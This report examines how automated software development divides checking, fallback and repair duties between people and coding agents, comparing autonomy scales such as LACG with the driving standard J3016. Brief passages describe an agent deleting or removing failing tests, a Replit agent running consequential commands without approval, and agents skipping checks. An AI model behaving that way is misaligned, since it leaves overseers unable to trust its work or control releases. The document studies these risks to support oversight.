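# Dividing Responsibility Between People and AI in Automated Software Development

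## What is handed over when AI writes software

Automated software development is the use of AI systems to write, change and test computer programs. Tools that suggest code have existed for several years, and since early 2025 developers have also had tools that turn a written request into a finished set of changes. At some companies, AI now produces most of the new code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports this figure but cautions that such numbers do not amount to an industry consensus.

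Besides writing code, delivering software involves checking each change, taking over if whoever is writing the code cannot finish, and repairing whatever goes wrong afterwards. In a team of people, those jobs fell fairly naturally to the person who wrote the code and to colleagues who could ask that person about it. When an AI system writes the code, the team has to decide who does each job and whether that person can do it.

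### From request to repair

Suppose a customer complains that an online shop's invoicing service charged her one cent too much. She bought three items at €0.99 each, plus 20% tax. The service calculates the tax on each item as €0.198, rounds it to €0.20, and adds the three amounts to get €0.60. If it had added first and rounded once, which we assume is the correct method, the tax would have been €0.594, which rounds to €0.59.

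In a team without AI, the product owner, who decides what the software should do, confirms the rule and files a request. A developer finds the rounding in the code and changes it on a branch. *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*, by GitHub, a platform where teams store and discuss code, describes a branch as a way to isolate development work from the rest of the project. The developer also writes an automated test, a small program that gives the service three items at €0.99 and fails unless the tax comes to €0.59. A server runs this test along with all the older ones.

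The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, its page shows the discussion, the history of the branch and the results of the automated checks. A colleague reads the change there and approves it or asks for revisions. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, trace this practice back to formal inspection meetings in the 1970s. The 100 developers they surveyed at five companies reported spending a median of about three hours a week on it. Reviewers look for errors, but Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, also lists other reasons for review: agreement on design, security, the spread of knowledge about the code, and ownership of it.

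After approval, the developer or a maintainer merges the change, or the platform merges it automatically once it meets every requirement, an option described in GitHub's *Pull requests documentation*. Many teams put a gate here, which stops work from proceeding until a specified check or approval is complete. An operations engineer, or a script that one maintains, then deploys the merged code to the servers that customers use, sometimes for a small share of customers first. From then on, the on-call engineer, whoever is assigned to answer alarms that week, handles failures. That engineer restores the previous version, repairs damaged records if necessary, and phones the change's author when the cause is unclear.

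### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion is used during the coding step and does not change who does the later steps. As the developer types, the tool proposes the rest of a line or block, which the developer accepts, edits or rejects.

With chat-based generation, the developer describes a piece of code in ordinary language, receives a function or a whole file, and copies it into the project. The tool does more of the writing, but the developer still runs the code, reads the error message and goes back to the tool with it. This process is tedious, but it keeps the developer aware of what the code does. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One contrasted this way of working with newer tools that take a single request and iterate by themselves, so that "you do not think".

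A coding agent carries out that loop itself. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define a coding agent as a large language model combined with a generic coding harness, the software that connects the model to files and commands. Their examples include Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task counts as complete. Given the rounding fault, an agent can search the code for the calculation, edit it, write a test, read the failure, edit again and open the pull request. In doing so, it takes over three steps that the developer used to perform.

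A product's name does not reliably identify the kind of tool in use, because the same product can take several forms. GitHub Copilot, for example, exists both as inline suggestion and as an agent. *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses its proposed six-level autonomy scale to grade a configuration on a given task rather than a product.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the history of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI tools, mostly from mid-2025. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Across all five, accounts classed as automated performed 0.24% of the merges. Because the study classifies accounts by type and name, an agent working through a developer's own login would count as a person,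 so the figures may overstate how often people start and merge pull requests.

Respondents to a more recent survey also wanted people to make the final decision. In August and September 2026, Ververs and colleagues asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. In 86% of answers, the human was given all or most of the responsibility for judging whether a change is ready to ship. Implementing a change and checking it with tests went to the agent in 66% of answers. For reviewing a change for gaps and risks, 36% of answers favored the human, 36% favored the agent, and the rest fell in between. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers reached through personal networks and LinkedIn. None of the 19 tasks covered deployment or on-call repair.

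### Three duties

The verification duty is the obligation to check that a change does what its requester intended and causes no unacceptable harm. An agent can do part of this work by running tests, but a test checks only what someone wrote it to check. The €0.59 test would pass even if the new code mishandled every invoice containing a discount, so someone has to decide whether the tests cover enough.

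The fallback duty is the obligation to take over, or to bring the work to a safe stop, when the agent fails or leaves the conditions for which the team approved it. The idea is familiar from self-driving cars. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) argues that Level 3 and Level 4 on the car industry's standard scale differ in who owns the fallback, not in driving skill. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state with no human available. Engineers call such a stable stopping point a minimal risk condition. In software, reaching one can take very little effort, since an unfinished branch that nobody merges leaves the live system unchanged.

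The recovery duty is the obligation to restore service, data or code after a faulty change or action has taken effect. It differs from fallback, which concerns work still in progress. Both may be needed when an agent stops halfway through altering a database, because somebody has to take over the unfinished work and the half-altered database has to be repaired.

Before agents, a team seldom had to say who held each of these duties, because whoever wrote a change was an obvious candidate for much of each. Existing controls rely on this. *Agentic process evidence* points out that a commit (a saved set of changes) carries an author's name, and that a reviewer approves the work of a colleague who will still be there to answer questions. When an agent writes the change, there is no such colleague to ask after its session ends.

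### Execution, authority, accountability and liability

Discussions of who is "responsible" for AI-written code tend to conflate several things. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) distinguish between authority, execution, verification, consequence and record when they compare what tool documentation and provider policies state about each event in the workflow.

Execution is the act itself, in this case an account merging the branch into the main code. Authority is permission to take an action or make a decision, and either a person or an agent can hold it. Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by accounts classed as automated. In 33 of them, a human had already completed a review, so the automated account executed a decision that a person had made. For the other 21, the log shows which account merged but not who decided to merge. A bot may have acted on its own, or a maintainer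 may have switched on automatic merging months earlier.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify an outcome to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Chung and Hassan note that a team may still be accountable for merged code when no person clearly accepted it and repository rules handled the last step. Liability is narrower and refers to a legal obligation to bear the cost of harm. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) documents how the providers of nine coding tools address liability in their terms of service.

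Most developers who have considered whether an agent can be accountable say it cannot. Project managers use a chart known as RACI to record who does a task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), and who should be consulted and informed. When Ververs and colleagues applied it to the writings of four experienced early adopters, they found agents responsible for a few tasks and accountable for none. In their survey, both users and non-users of agents overwhelmingly agreed that developers should be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. This fits the definition, since an agent has no job, money or professional standing to lose. Dorner and colleagues note that developers stay formally accountable when tools do part of the evaluating, but it becomes less clear whose judgment an approval expresses.

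The near-unanimity also leaves open which developer is meant. "Developers" could mean the one who wrote the request, the one who approved the pull request, or the one who was on call when the code failed.

### Accountable without the means to act

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed short Python tasks using a coding agent. One task was to combine a member's charges into a running total. The researchers had arranged for the agent's code to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them, and for the supplied checks to pass anyway. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should return to zero.

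This was the easiest of the planted faults, and participants fixed it in 75% of attempts. Over all the tasks with a silent fault, they fixed 28 of 71. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant described understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and so accepting the code and running the test cases. This person still had the power to open the code, edit it and refuse to hand it over, but lacked the knowledge to use that power. The tasks were short, the faults were planted and at least one participant felt that little was at stake, so the failure rate should not be applied to working teams. The confidence of the people who missed the fault is more worrying, because it removes their reason to ask for help.

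People can also lose knowledge later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their comprehension of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent, and anyone who takes over or repairs software is in roughly that position. Reviewers can run short of time. The same paper cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another who described a backlog of pull requests because generation outpaced review. An on-call engineer may understand a fault perfectly but lack the access to fix it, for example if their login can restart the service but cannot correct a customer's record.

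### The invoicing job

The shop now asks a coding agent to fix its rounding fault. The agent has to change the code so that rounding happens at the end of the calculation. The shop also stores a running balance for each customer, and those balances include the extra cents from past invoices, so the agent has to write a script to correct the balances in 40,000 accounts. Restoring the old code would take minutes, but it would not recover a balance that the script had overwritten.

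These people are involved:

- The product owner asked for the fix and knows how an invoice should come out, but does not read code.
- The developer writes the request, starts the agent and watches over its work.
- The reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it.
- The database administrator controls who and what may alter customer records.
- The on-call engineer answers alarms from the live service and did not take part in the change.

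The customers, whose money it is, see none of this.

The reviewer can check the new rounding code by reading it line by line. The script is harder to check because reading it does not show which of the 40,000 balances it will change or by how much. The product owner could recognise a wrong balance but does not take part in the review.

Who takes over if the script stops after 15,000 accounts, in the evening, when the developer has gone home? Some balances would be right and others wrong, and restarting from the beginning could deduct the same cents twice.

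Suppose that three weeks later the accounts department finds that the script also altered balances for orders the shop had already refunded, and someone has to correct them. The on-call engineer does not have permission to change customer records. The database administrator does, but cannot tell what the balances should be. The developer remembers the request, but would have to use the script and whatever record the session left to work out how the agent chose the accounts.

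## Stating the task, the conditions and the level of automation

The shop needs to state what work it is handing to the agent, and under what conditions, before it names someone to take over from the agent. Car makers faced a similar problem when vehicles began to do some of the driving, and several proposals for describing AI-written software borrow their solution.

### Four terms from the driving standard

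SAE International is an association of engineers that publishes voluntary standards for vehicles. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, uses four terms to sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. *Defining AI-Native Systems* emphasizes this exclusion, arguing that people choose the destination at every level of automation. But J3016 allows a delivery fleet to automate even that choice, provided a person has set the purpose.

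The operational design domain is the set of operating conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A domain can also specify weather, road type or visible lane markings, and the system works as designed only when all the conditions are met.

Fallback in driving, like the fallback duty in software, applies when the system fails in a way that affects its driving or when it leaves its domain. A person who performs the fallback may carry on driving, but a system that performs it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which means a stable stop, perhaps on the shoulder with the hazard lamps on and roadside assistance called.

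SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. For example, a system may drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to respond safely when something goes wrong.

### How fallback separates Level 3 from Level 4

At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At both levels, the driver watches the road and corrects the system when necessary. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, including watching the road.

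Suppose a Level 3 system is driving through a motorway traffic jam and reaches a crash it cannot get past. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat takes over. That person need not have been watching the road, but must be qualified to drive and able to respond. With a Level 4 system, nobody has to respond. When the motorway ends, the vehicle may prompt its passenger to resume driving, but if the passenger is asleep, it stops somewhere safe by itself.

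A driving system's level depends on whether its design ever relies on a person to perform the fallback, however rarely that person has to act. Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case that calls for it. J3016 does not allow the label "Level 3.5" for such systems. A system that only occasionally needs a remote person to take over is also at Level 3.

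Asking a person for advice does not by itself lower the level of automation. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle is still at Level 4 because it could have stayed safely where it was if nobody had answered.

A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the domain.

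The manufacturer assigns a level of automation to express how it intends the system and the user to share the work, so the level can't be measured. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still holds the fallback role but is failing to perform it. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a pull request without reading it still has a duty to verify it, and a description of the arrangement will look the same whether or not the reviewer did any work.

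### From driving to software

*Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)* has a counterpart for each of the four terms. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to the shop's rounding fault.

| J3016 | LACG | The rounding fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic driving task | Software Development Task (SDT), the piece of work that a team delegates | Move the rounding to the end of the tax calculation |
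| Operational design domain | Operational Capability Domain (OCD), the conditions for which the configuration is suitable | The invoicing code, on a branch, with its existing tests and no access to customer records |
| Fallback | Fallback responsibility | The developer finishes or abandons the fix if the agent gets stuck |
| Minimal risk condition | Minimal risk condition | An unmerged branch and an unchanged live service |

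J3016's terms do not transfer exactly to software. Driving consists of the same few activities on every trip, so J3016 can define the task once. A software task may be a one-line correction or a new payment system, so somebody has to describe it each time. A product owner's decision to round an invoice once, at the end, is the closest equivalent to choosing a destination. That decision comes before the delegated task, and an agent given the wrong rule may implement it correctly.

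Conditions are also harder to enforce in software. Under J3016, systems at Levels 3 and 4 monitor the limits of their own domain and do not engage outside it. Permissions can enforce some conditions on a software agent. For example, an agent without credentials for the customer database cannot alter a balance there. But suppose the shop approves the agent only for invoices without discounts. That limit exists only in a document, and the function the agent edits may also handle discounted invoices, so either the agent or a person has to notice the conflict.

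An agent can also fail without any visible sign, since code that passes every test may still be wrong. The agent then does not ask anyone to take over, and the fault will get through unless someone checks the change. J3016 makes watching for problems part of the driving task and passes it to the system at Level 3. Code review has no fixed level at which checking passes to the system. Unlike passengers in an automated car, a team can let an agent work unwatched for an hour and then review everything it did before any of it takes effect.

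The minimal risk condition changes most. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) adapts J3016 to organizations' information systems in general and replaces the safe stop with rollback to a stable state. It calls the adaptation "not mechanical", and its own Level 4 requires automated actions to follow a rule about reversibility. The shop's balance correction shows why such a rule is necessary. A car stopped on the shoulder is fairly safe, but a script that stops at account 15,000 has not reached a stable state until someone or something finishes the job or undoes it.

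### The six levels of LACG

The abstract of the LACG study names levels L0 to L5 but does not define each one. *Levels of automated code development*, a short summary by Staron, a professor of software engineering, describes L1 to L5 in about a sentence each. The table below follows his descriptions, except for L0, which is entirely inferred. An asterisk marks each inference, drawn either from the analogy with driving or from what the rest of a description implies.

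| Level | Who executes | Who integrates the code | Who checks | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person* | Person* | Person* | Person* |
| L1, assisted generation | Person, with AI completing small pieces of code | Person* | Person* | Person |
| L2, partial generation | AI writes whole functions or classes on request | Person | Person | Person* |
| L3, conditional automation | AI carries out a task of several steps, such as a bug fix, under restricted conditions | AI, within the task* | AI runs tests and a person judges the result* | Person |
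| L4, high automation | AI develops a whole subsystem under broader conditions | AI* | AI* | AI |
| L5, full automation | AI does any software work, without restriction | AI* | AI* | AI, which also has the recovery duty |

At L1 the tool helps with code that the developer is already writing. At L2 the developer describes a function and the tool writes all of it, but the developer still has to fit it into the program and check whether it works. An L3 system, such as a coding agent fixing a bug, fits the code into the program itself, but the developer must still step in when its attempts fail.

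The fallback duty moves to the system at L4, as in the driving standard. Staron writes that an L4 system "owns the operational fallback", and he mentions recovery only at L5. If his wording is exact, an L4 system must be able to stop its own work safely, but people may still have to repair the damage from a change it has already deployed. The three duties would then not all move together, since fallback would pass to the system at L4 and recovery at L5, and it is unclear when verification would pass. This reading rests on only a few phrases in a summary, so a team using the scale should state who has the recovery duty rather than rely on the level to imply it.

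Names such as "fully autonomous" are no substitute for stating the task, the conditions and the level of automation. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) uses that name for the top level of its scale, where a system finds work, assigns it to agents, merges the results and rolls back failures. Even there, people must review changes to high-risk parts of the code however confident the AI is, and the system notifies people of decisions that require their judgment. Whether this counts as L5, or even L4, in LACG's terms depends on what happens when nobody reads the notification. The system may own its fallback if the work waits in a safe state, but a person still owns it if the work is stuck partway through.

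### Rating a configuration instead of a product

A rating by Chen and colleagues specifies the configuration, the task and the conditions (OCD). The level may change if any of these three changes.

Similarly, SAE International explains that a car's level of driving automation at any moment is that of whichever feature is engaged. A single car may have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking.

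Coding tools vary in the same way, but the differences are harder to see because they are often only a change of setting. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), which has a rival scale modeled on J3016, lists GitHub Copilot as an example of its Level 2. That rating does not suit Copilot when it works as an agent. Rating whole products would also tempt vendors to advertise the highest level any setting allows, and a buyer could pay for an L3 product and use it at L1.

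### Rating the invoicing job

Applying Staron's descriptions to the shop gives the following ratings. The same agent appears in every row except the first.

| Configuration | Task and conditions | Level | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion in the editor | The developer changes the rounding code | L1 | Developer |
| The agent may read the code and propose a replacement function | The developer inserts the function and runs the tests | L2 | Developer |
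| The agent may edit a branch, run tests and open a pull request | Changing the rounding code, without access to customer records | L3 | Developer |
| The agent may also write to the live database | Correcting 40,000 balances | L3 | A person whom the shop has yet to name |
| The agent's script runs inside a process that can stop and undo its work | Correcting the balances in small batches | Possibly L4 | The automated process |

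Giving the agent permission to edit files and run commands moves it from L2 to L3, even though the model, the product and the rounding fault stay the same. A change in conditions can move it back to L2. Suppose the developer finds that part of the tax calculation is in an older module with no tests. The shop approved the agent for code with tests, so its L3 rating does not cover this module. The agent would be at L2 for this part of the work if the developer let it read the module and suggest a function, but inserted and checked the function by hand.

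Giving the agent access to the live database leaves it at L3, because a person must still take over if it fails. But the job becomes far more dangerous. A developer can leave a failure on a branch until the next day, while someone may have to act the same evening if the agent fails while working on customer balances. A database administrator who is told only that "the agent works at L3" therefore learns very little about what they might have to do if it fails.

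The shop could reach L4 by having the script correct 500 accounts at a time, each batch inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. The script would also record which accounts it had finished. If a batch failed, the database would discard it and the script would stop, without anyone having to intervene overnight. In the morning the developer could restart from the record without deducting the same cents twice.

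This arrangement satisfies the fallback test only if it works for every failure that could occur under the stated conditions. If one kind of failure needs a person to resolve it, the job is at L3. A second obstacle to L4 is that Staron describes it as the development of whole subsystems, and correcting balances is a much narrower job. J3016 sets no such minimum size, so an airport shuttle can be at Level 4. Even a perfect safe stop would not have caught the shop's other problem, the altered balances on refunded orders, because the script would have completed those batches without any sign of failure.

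If an agent's session dies while it is working on a branch, the work is already in a minimal risk condition without anyone having to act. That probably does not make the agent Level 4, because owning the fallback includes recognizing when to stop. In J3016, a Level 4 system has to respond to its own failures and to the limits of its domain. A coding agent that has misunderstood the request will often open the pull request anyway, and the reviewer has to discover that it should have stopped. Stopping safely is so easy on a branch that the minimal risk condition does little to distinguish one agent from another there, but it matters much more once the work can change something live.

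Suppose the shop decides to let the agent change the rounding code on a branch and then, as a separate task, run the script on the live database without the batches. Both tasks are at L3. A usable record of the first would be short:

- **Configuration:** the agent and its version, with permission to edit the invoicing code on a branch, run the tests and open a pull request.
- **Task:** move the rounding to the end of the tax calculation.
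- **Conditions:** modules that have tests, invoices without discounts, no access to customer records.
- **Level:** L3.
- **Takes over:** the developer.

The record for the balances would have a blank in its last line, and it is better to discover this while writing the record than at account 15,000.

### What the LACG ratings establish

Chen and colleagues applied their scale to 30 configurations of current coding tools, which they describe as representative, and prepared a record of each from dated public documentation. To keep vendors' marketing claims out of the ratings, they separated what a vendor declares a tool can do from evidence of what such tools do routinely. They used documentation only to identify each configuration and its declared abilities. They used independent benchmarks, studies of agents and studies of productivity to help set the boundaries between levels.

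Three raters then classified all 30 records using a coding manual. They had expertise in software engineering or AI coding tools and no ties to the researchers or the vendors. The records were blinded, which normally means removing names that might sway a rater. All three raters chose the same level for 28 of the 30 configurations. In the other two cases, two raters agreed and the third was one level away.

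The study summarizes this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agreed no more than if the same ratings had been assigned at random. The study's ordinal alpha, which treats a disagreement of one level as less serious than a disagreement of two, was 0.963. J3016 states that its levels are only names and imply no ranking, and on that view every disagreement should count equally. Alpha can be roughly recalculated on that basis. Three raters make three pairs for each configuration, or 90 pairs in total, and 4 of those pairs (4.4%) disagreed. Assigning the study's final mix of levels at random would make about 63% of pairs disagree. Alpha is then 1 − 0.044/0.63, or about 0.93, so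 the agreement is high on either view.

After the researchers resolved the two disagreements, six configurations were at L1, nine at L2 and fifteen at L3. None reached L4 or L5, because none met the criterion for fallback responsibility.

These figures show that three knowledgeable people, given the same records and manual, will reach nearly the same ratings. A scale needs this consistency to be useful for comparison. The test was fairly easy, however, because the raters did not have to find the documentation or decide which parts of it mattered. Two teams that each gathered their own documentation might agree less. The final sample also had no configuration at L4, so the study offers little evidence that raters would recognize one, even though the fallback duty shifts from one party to the other at the boundary between L3 and L4.

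The figures don't measure how the tools behave, because nobody ran the tools as part of the rating. If a vendor's documentation described an agent that stops and asks for help whenever a test fails, but the real agent sometimes deleted the test, all three raters would still read the same description and choose the same level, and alpha would be just as high. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their statistics test the consistency of classification, and they leave safety, productivity and performance to later studies. Levels in the driving standard also reflect intentions, but the manufacturer assigns them with knowledge of its own design and testing, while a rater working from a public web page knows much less.

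Another approach is to rate autonomy by what a system did in a particular case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures involving AI agents, codes autonomy by the authority the system exercised during the event, "not the product's advertised maximum". One entry concerns an agent from Replit, a coding platform, that issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. The registry codes it as semi-autonomous because it was acting within a coding task that a user had delegated. This method captures behavior that documentation may leave out, but a catalog of failures cannot show how the same configuration behaves when nothing goes wrong.

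### A later product that can approve and merge

The LACG ratings describe the documentation as it stood in May 2026. In November, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, launched a set of agents that take on more of the delivery process. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), Claude Ship can review a pull request, fix problems in it and approve it under a policy that the team writes in ordinary language. If the team has also switched on GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can be merged without any human action.

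Claude Ship illustrates why a product needs more than one rating. Administrators enable it one repository at a time, and Anthropic advises teams to begin in an observe-only mode. The team also chooses which changes always go to a person. The same product may therefore only observe in the invoicing repository, where people approve the changes, and approve routine changes by itself in another repository.

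The Tech Portal does not report any claim that the product is responsible for the fallback. One of the agents comments after each update on what it changed and how to roll the change back, but someone still has to follow those instructions. Anthropic also warns that the product may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. The company reports that the share of reverted changes on its Claude Code team fell by more than 40% between June and September, but nobody outside the company has checked this figure. It measures how often the team had to undo a change, not who undid it.

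So permission to merge is not evidence of L4 and, if anything, makes L4 harder to reach. If the agent fails while a change waits in a pull request, the live service stays as it was. Where every merged change is deployed automatically, the same failure after approval reaches customers, and a system responsible for the fallback would have to stop the rollout and restore a stable state by itself. This one case does not settle whether any other product released since May claims L4. A vendor that does claim it should be able to state the task and conditions it covers, and what the system will do when nobody responds.

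## Other ways to describe delegation, and objections to a single scale

A LACG level depends mainly on who does the work and who takes over if the agent fails. Other scales measure the size of the job, the user's role, the agent's authority, the risk of the task, or the evidence that justifies the agent's autonomy. Most also use small whole numbers, so two teams that report "level 3" on different scales may be describing very different arrangements.

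### The size of the job

*Agentic Software Engineering* grades tools by what a person can ask of them. A Level 1 tool predicts the next few words of code. A Level 2 tool turns a planned change, such as the description of a function, into a block of code. A Level 3 tool turns a technical goal, such as adding a cache, into a plan of changes across the project. At Level 4, the person gives a broad mandate, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and the system works out which goals follow from it. Level 5 extends this to any technical domain.

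*DAnTE* (Melegati and Guerra, 2023) proposes a similar scale that also covers tools without AI. A Level 1 tool reports a problem, and a Level 2 tool suggests a correction. A Level 3 tool, or "local generator", writes a function or class. A Level 4 tool, or "global generator", designs and writes a complete solution that a developer still has to verify. At Level 5, the developer only states the requirements.

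The two scales give different numbers to the same ability. The older GitHub Copilot, which wrote single functions, is at Level 2 in LACG and Level 3 in DAnTE. Unlike LACG, DAnTE also separates the size of a job from the duties around it, such as checking and finishing the work. An agent that builds a small application from a description fits DAnTE's Level 4 even if a person must check all of it and finish whatever the agent could not do. In LACG, the agent would not reach Level 4 if a person had to take over.

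### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after what the user does:

- **Operator (Level 1):** the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator (Level 2):** both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
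- **Consultant (Level 3):** the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no direct way to take control.
- **Approver (Level 4):** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- **Observer (Level 5):** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

To show that the level is a design choice, they describe one agent working at all five levels with the same model, tools and request. A very capable agent can operate at Level 1 if its designers make it wait for instructions, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. At the consultant level, a person with the fallback duty may be expected to take over from an agent whose interface offers no way to do so. This is usually not a problem with coding agents, because the developer can open the branch and edit the files.

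Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This would test behavior, which the LACG ratings did not. However, an agent that stalls because its designers told it to wait for approval could get the same result as one that cannot do the task.

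The scale leaves out too many members of a software team. Its "user" is whoever issued the request, so it omits the reviewer and the on-call engineer. Its terms are also easy to confuse with those of other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside a scale that names the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3.

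### Authority over a change and authority over the rules

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority in the automated process that tests and releases software. Data-plane authority covers actions within the process, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers changes to the process itself, including its configuration, deployment policies and approval gates.

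Suppose an old test fails after the shop's agent corrects the rounding. The agent uses data-plane authority if it edits the rounding code again, but control-plane authority if it removes the test from the list that every change must pass. Removing the test weakens the check on every later change to the invoicing service.

Barnes and colleagues looked at research prototypes and vendors' public documentation and found that most agents worked within narrow limits, with a person approving changes before they were merged into the main code. Safety came mainly from the surrounding pull requests, permissions and gates, not from any guarantee about the agent. Methods for evaluating such agents lagged behind their deployment. No system they examined could exercise control-plane authority without human approval. However, they chose the systems as examples and did not search systematically, and they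 warn that vendors' documentation may be incomplete or colored by marketing, so they could easily have missed an exception.

They also worry about gradual escalation. A team might first let an agent write patches, then let it edit the files that configure the tests, and later let it adjust the threshold for stopping a deployment. Each step can look reasonable while people slowly lose control of what gets released.

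Claude Ship can approve a pull request under a policy that the team has written. It uses the approval gate but does not alter it, so it does not exercise control-plane authority as Barnes and colleagues define the term. But when automatic merging is on, a person no longer has to approve each change, and the distinction does not capture this. A description of an agent's authority should therefore state separately whether the agent may propose changes, approve them, and alter the rules for approval.

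### The risk of the task

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, bases the amount of human oversight on the task. The framework, which is for regulated industries such as banking, places each task in one of three tiers, with the most oversight in Tier 1. The tier depends on whether the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how directly the code affects customers, whether it can be rolled back without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

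In Kang's fictional bank, lowering the threshold for a loan is a Tier 1 task. A person approves the agent's approach before the agent writes code, and later authorizes the deployment. Adding a date filter to the mobile app is a Tier 2 task, where the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves deployment. Adding retry logic to an internal pipeline is a Tier 3 task, where the change deploys automatically and is monitored for problems.

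The published algorithm has weaknesses. It checks the properties in a fixed order. Any task that directly affects customers, unless it has already gone to Tier 1 for regulatory reasons, goes to Tier 2 before the algorithm checks whether the change is reversible or how reliable the classification is. Kang claims that uncertain cases go to Tier 1, but an uncertain case that directly affects customers would stop at Tier 2. An irreversible change to a purely internal system can end up in Tier 3, without anyone approving it.

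Kang has no data from real deployments. The estimate that the tiers preserve about 91% of an agent's speed is a weighted average of assumptions: 70% of tasks in Tier 3 at 98% of full speed, 20% in Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% in Tier 1 at 55%.

### Evidence for granting or withdrawing autonomy

Kang lets a team relax its chosen tier only after at least 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. An anomaly or a security incident immediately returns the task to stricter oversight.

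*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) includes evidence requirements in its five-level scale, which runs from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys unattended within a policy. To work at L2, where it edits code without approval at each step and then hands it back, an agent must have independent evidence for every claim that it has finished a task, or flag the claim as unverified. L4 requires signed records of where each change came from and automatic withdrawal of autonomy if results get worse. A model upgrade that made the agent skip more checks could therefore lower the agent's level, even though nobody had changed its permissions.

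A study of 45 real sessions with a coding agent estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). All the sessions came from one developer and one product, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere. The study's prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed. According to the study's roadmap, the prototype can support L1 today but can't support L2 until it records the outcomes of checks.

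Feng and colleagues similarly propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment, for example by adding a tool that can alter a database. Under both proposals, autonomy is a permission that can expire, but neither proposal has a track record.

### One configuration on seven scales

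The shop's agent may edit the invoicing code on a branch, run the tests and open a pull request. In this example, the developer leaves it to work and hears from it only when it is stuck or finished, and no regulator requires human oversight of this code.

| Description | What it measures | Fixing the rounding on a branch |
|---|---|---|
| LACG | Who does the work and who takes over | L3 |
| *Agentic Software Engineering* | The size of the request | Level 2 or 3 |
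| Melegati and Guerra | How much software the tool generates | Level 3, local generator |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, approver |
| Barnes and colleagues | The type of authority | Data plane |
| Kang | The risk of the task | Tier 2 |
| Khan and K S | What the agent may do, given the evidence | The permissions of L2 without the evidence for it |

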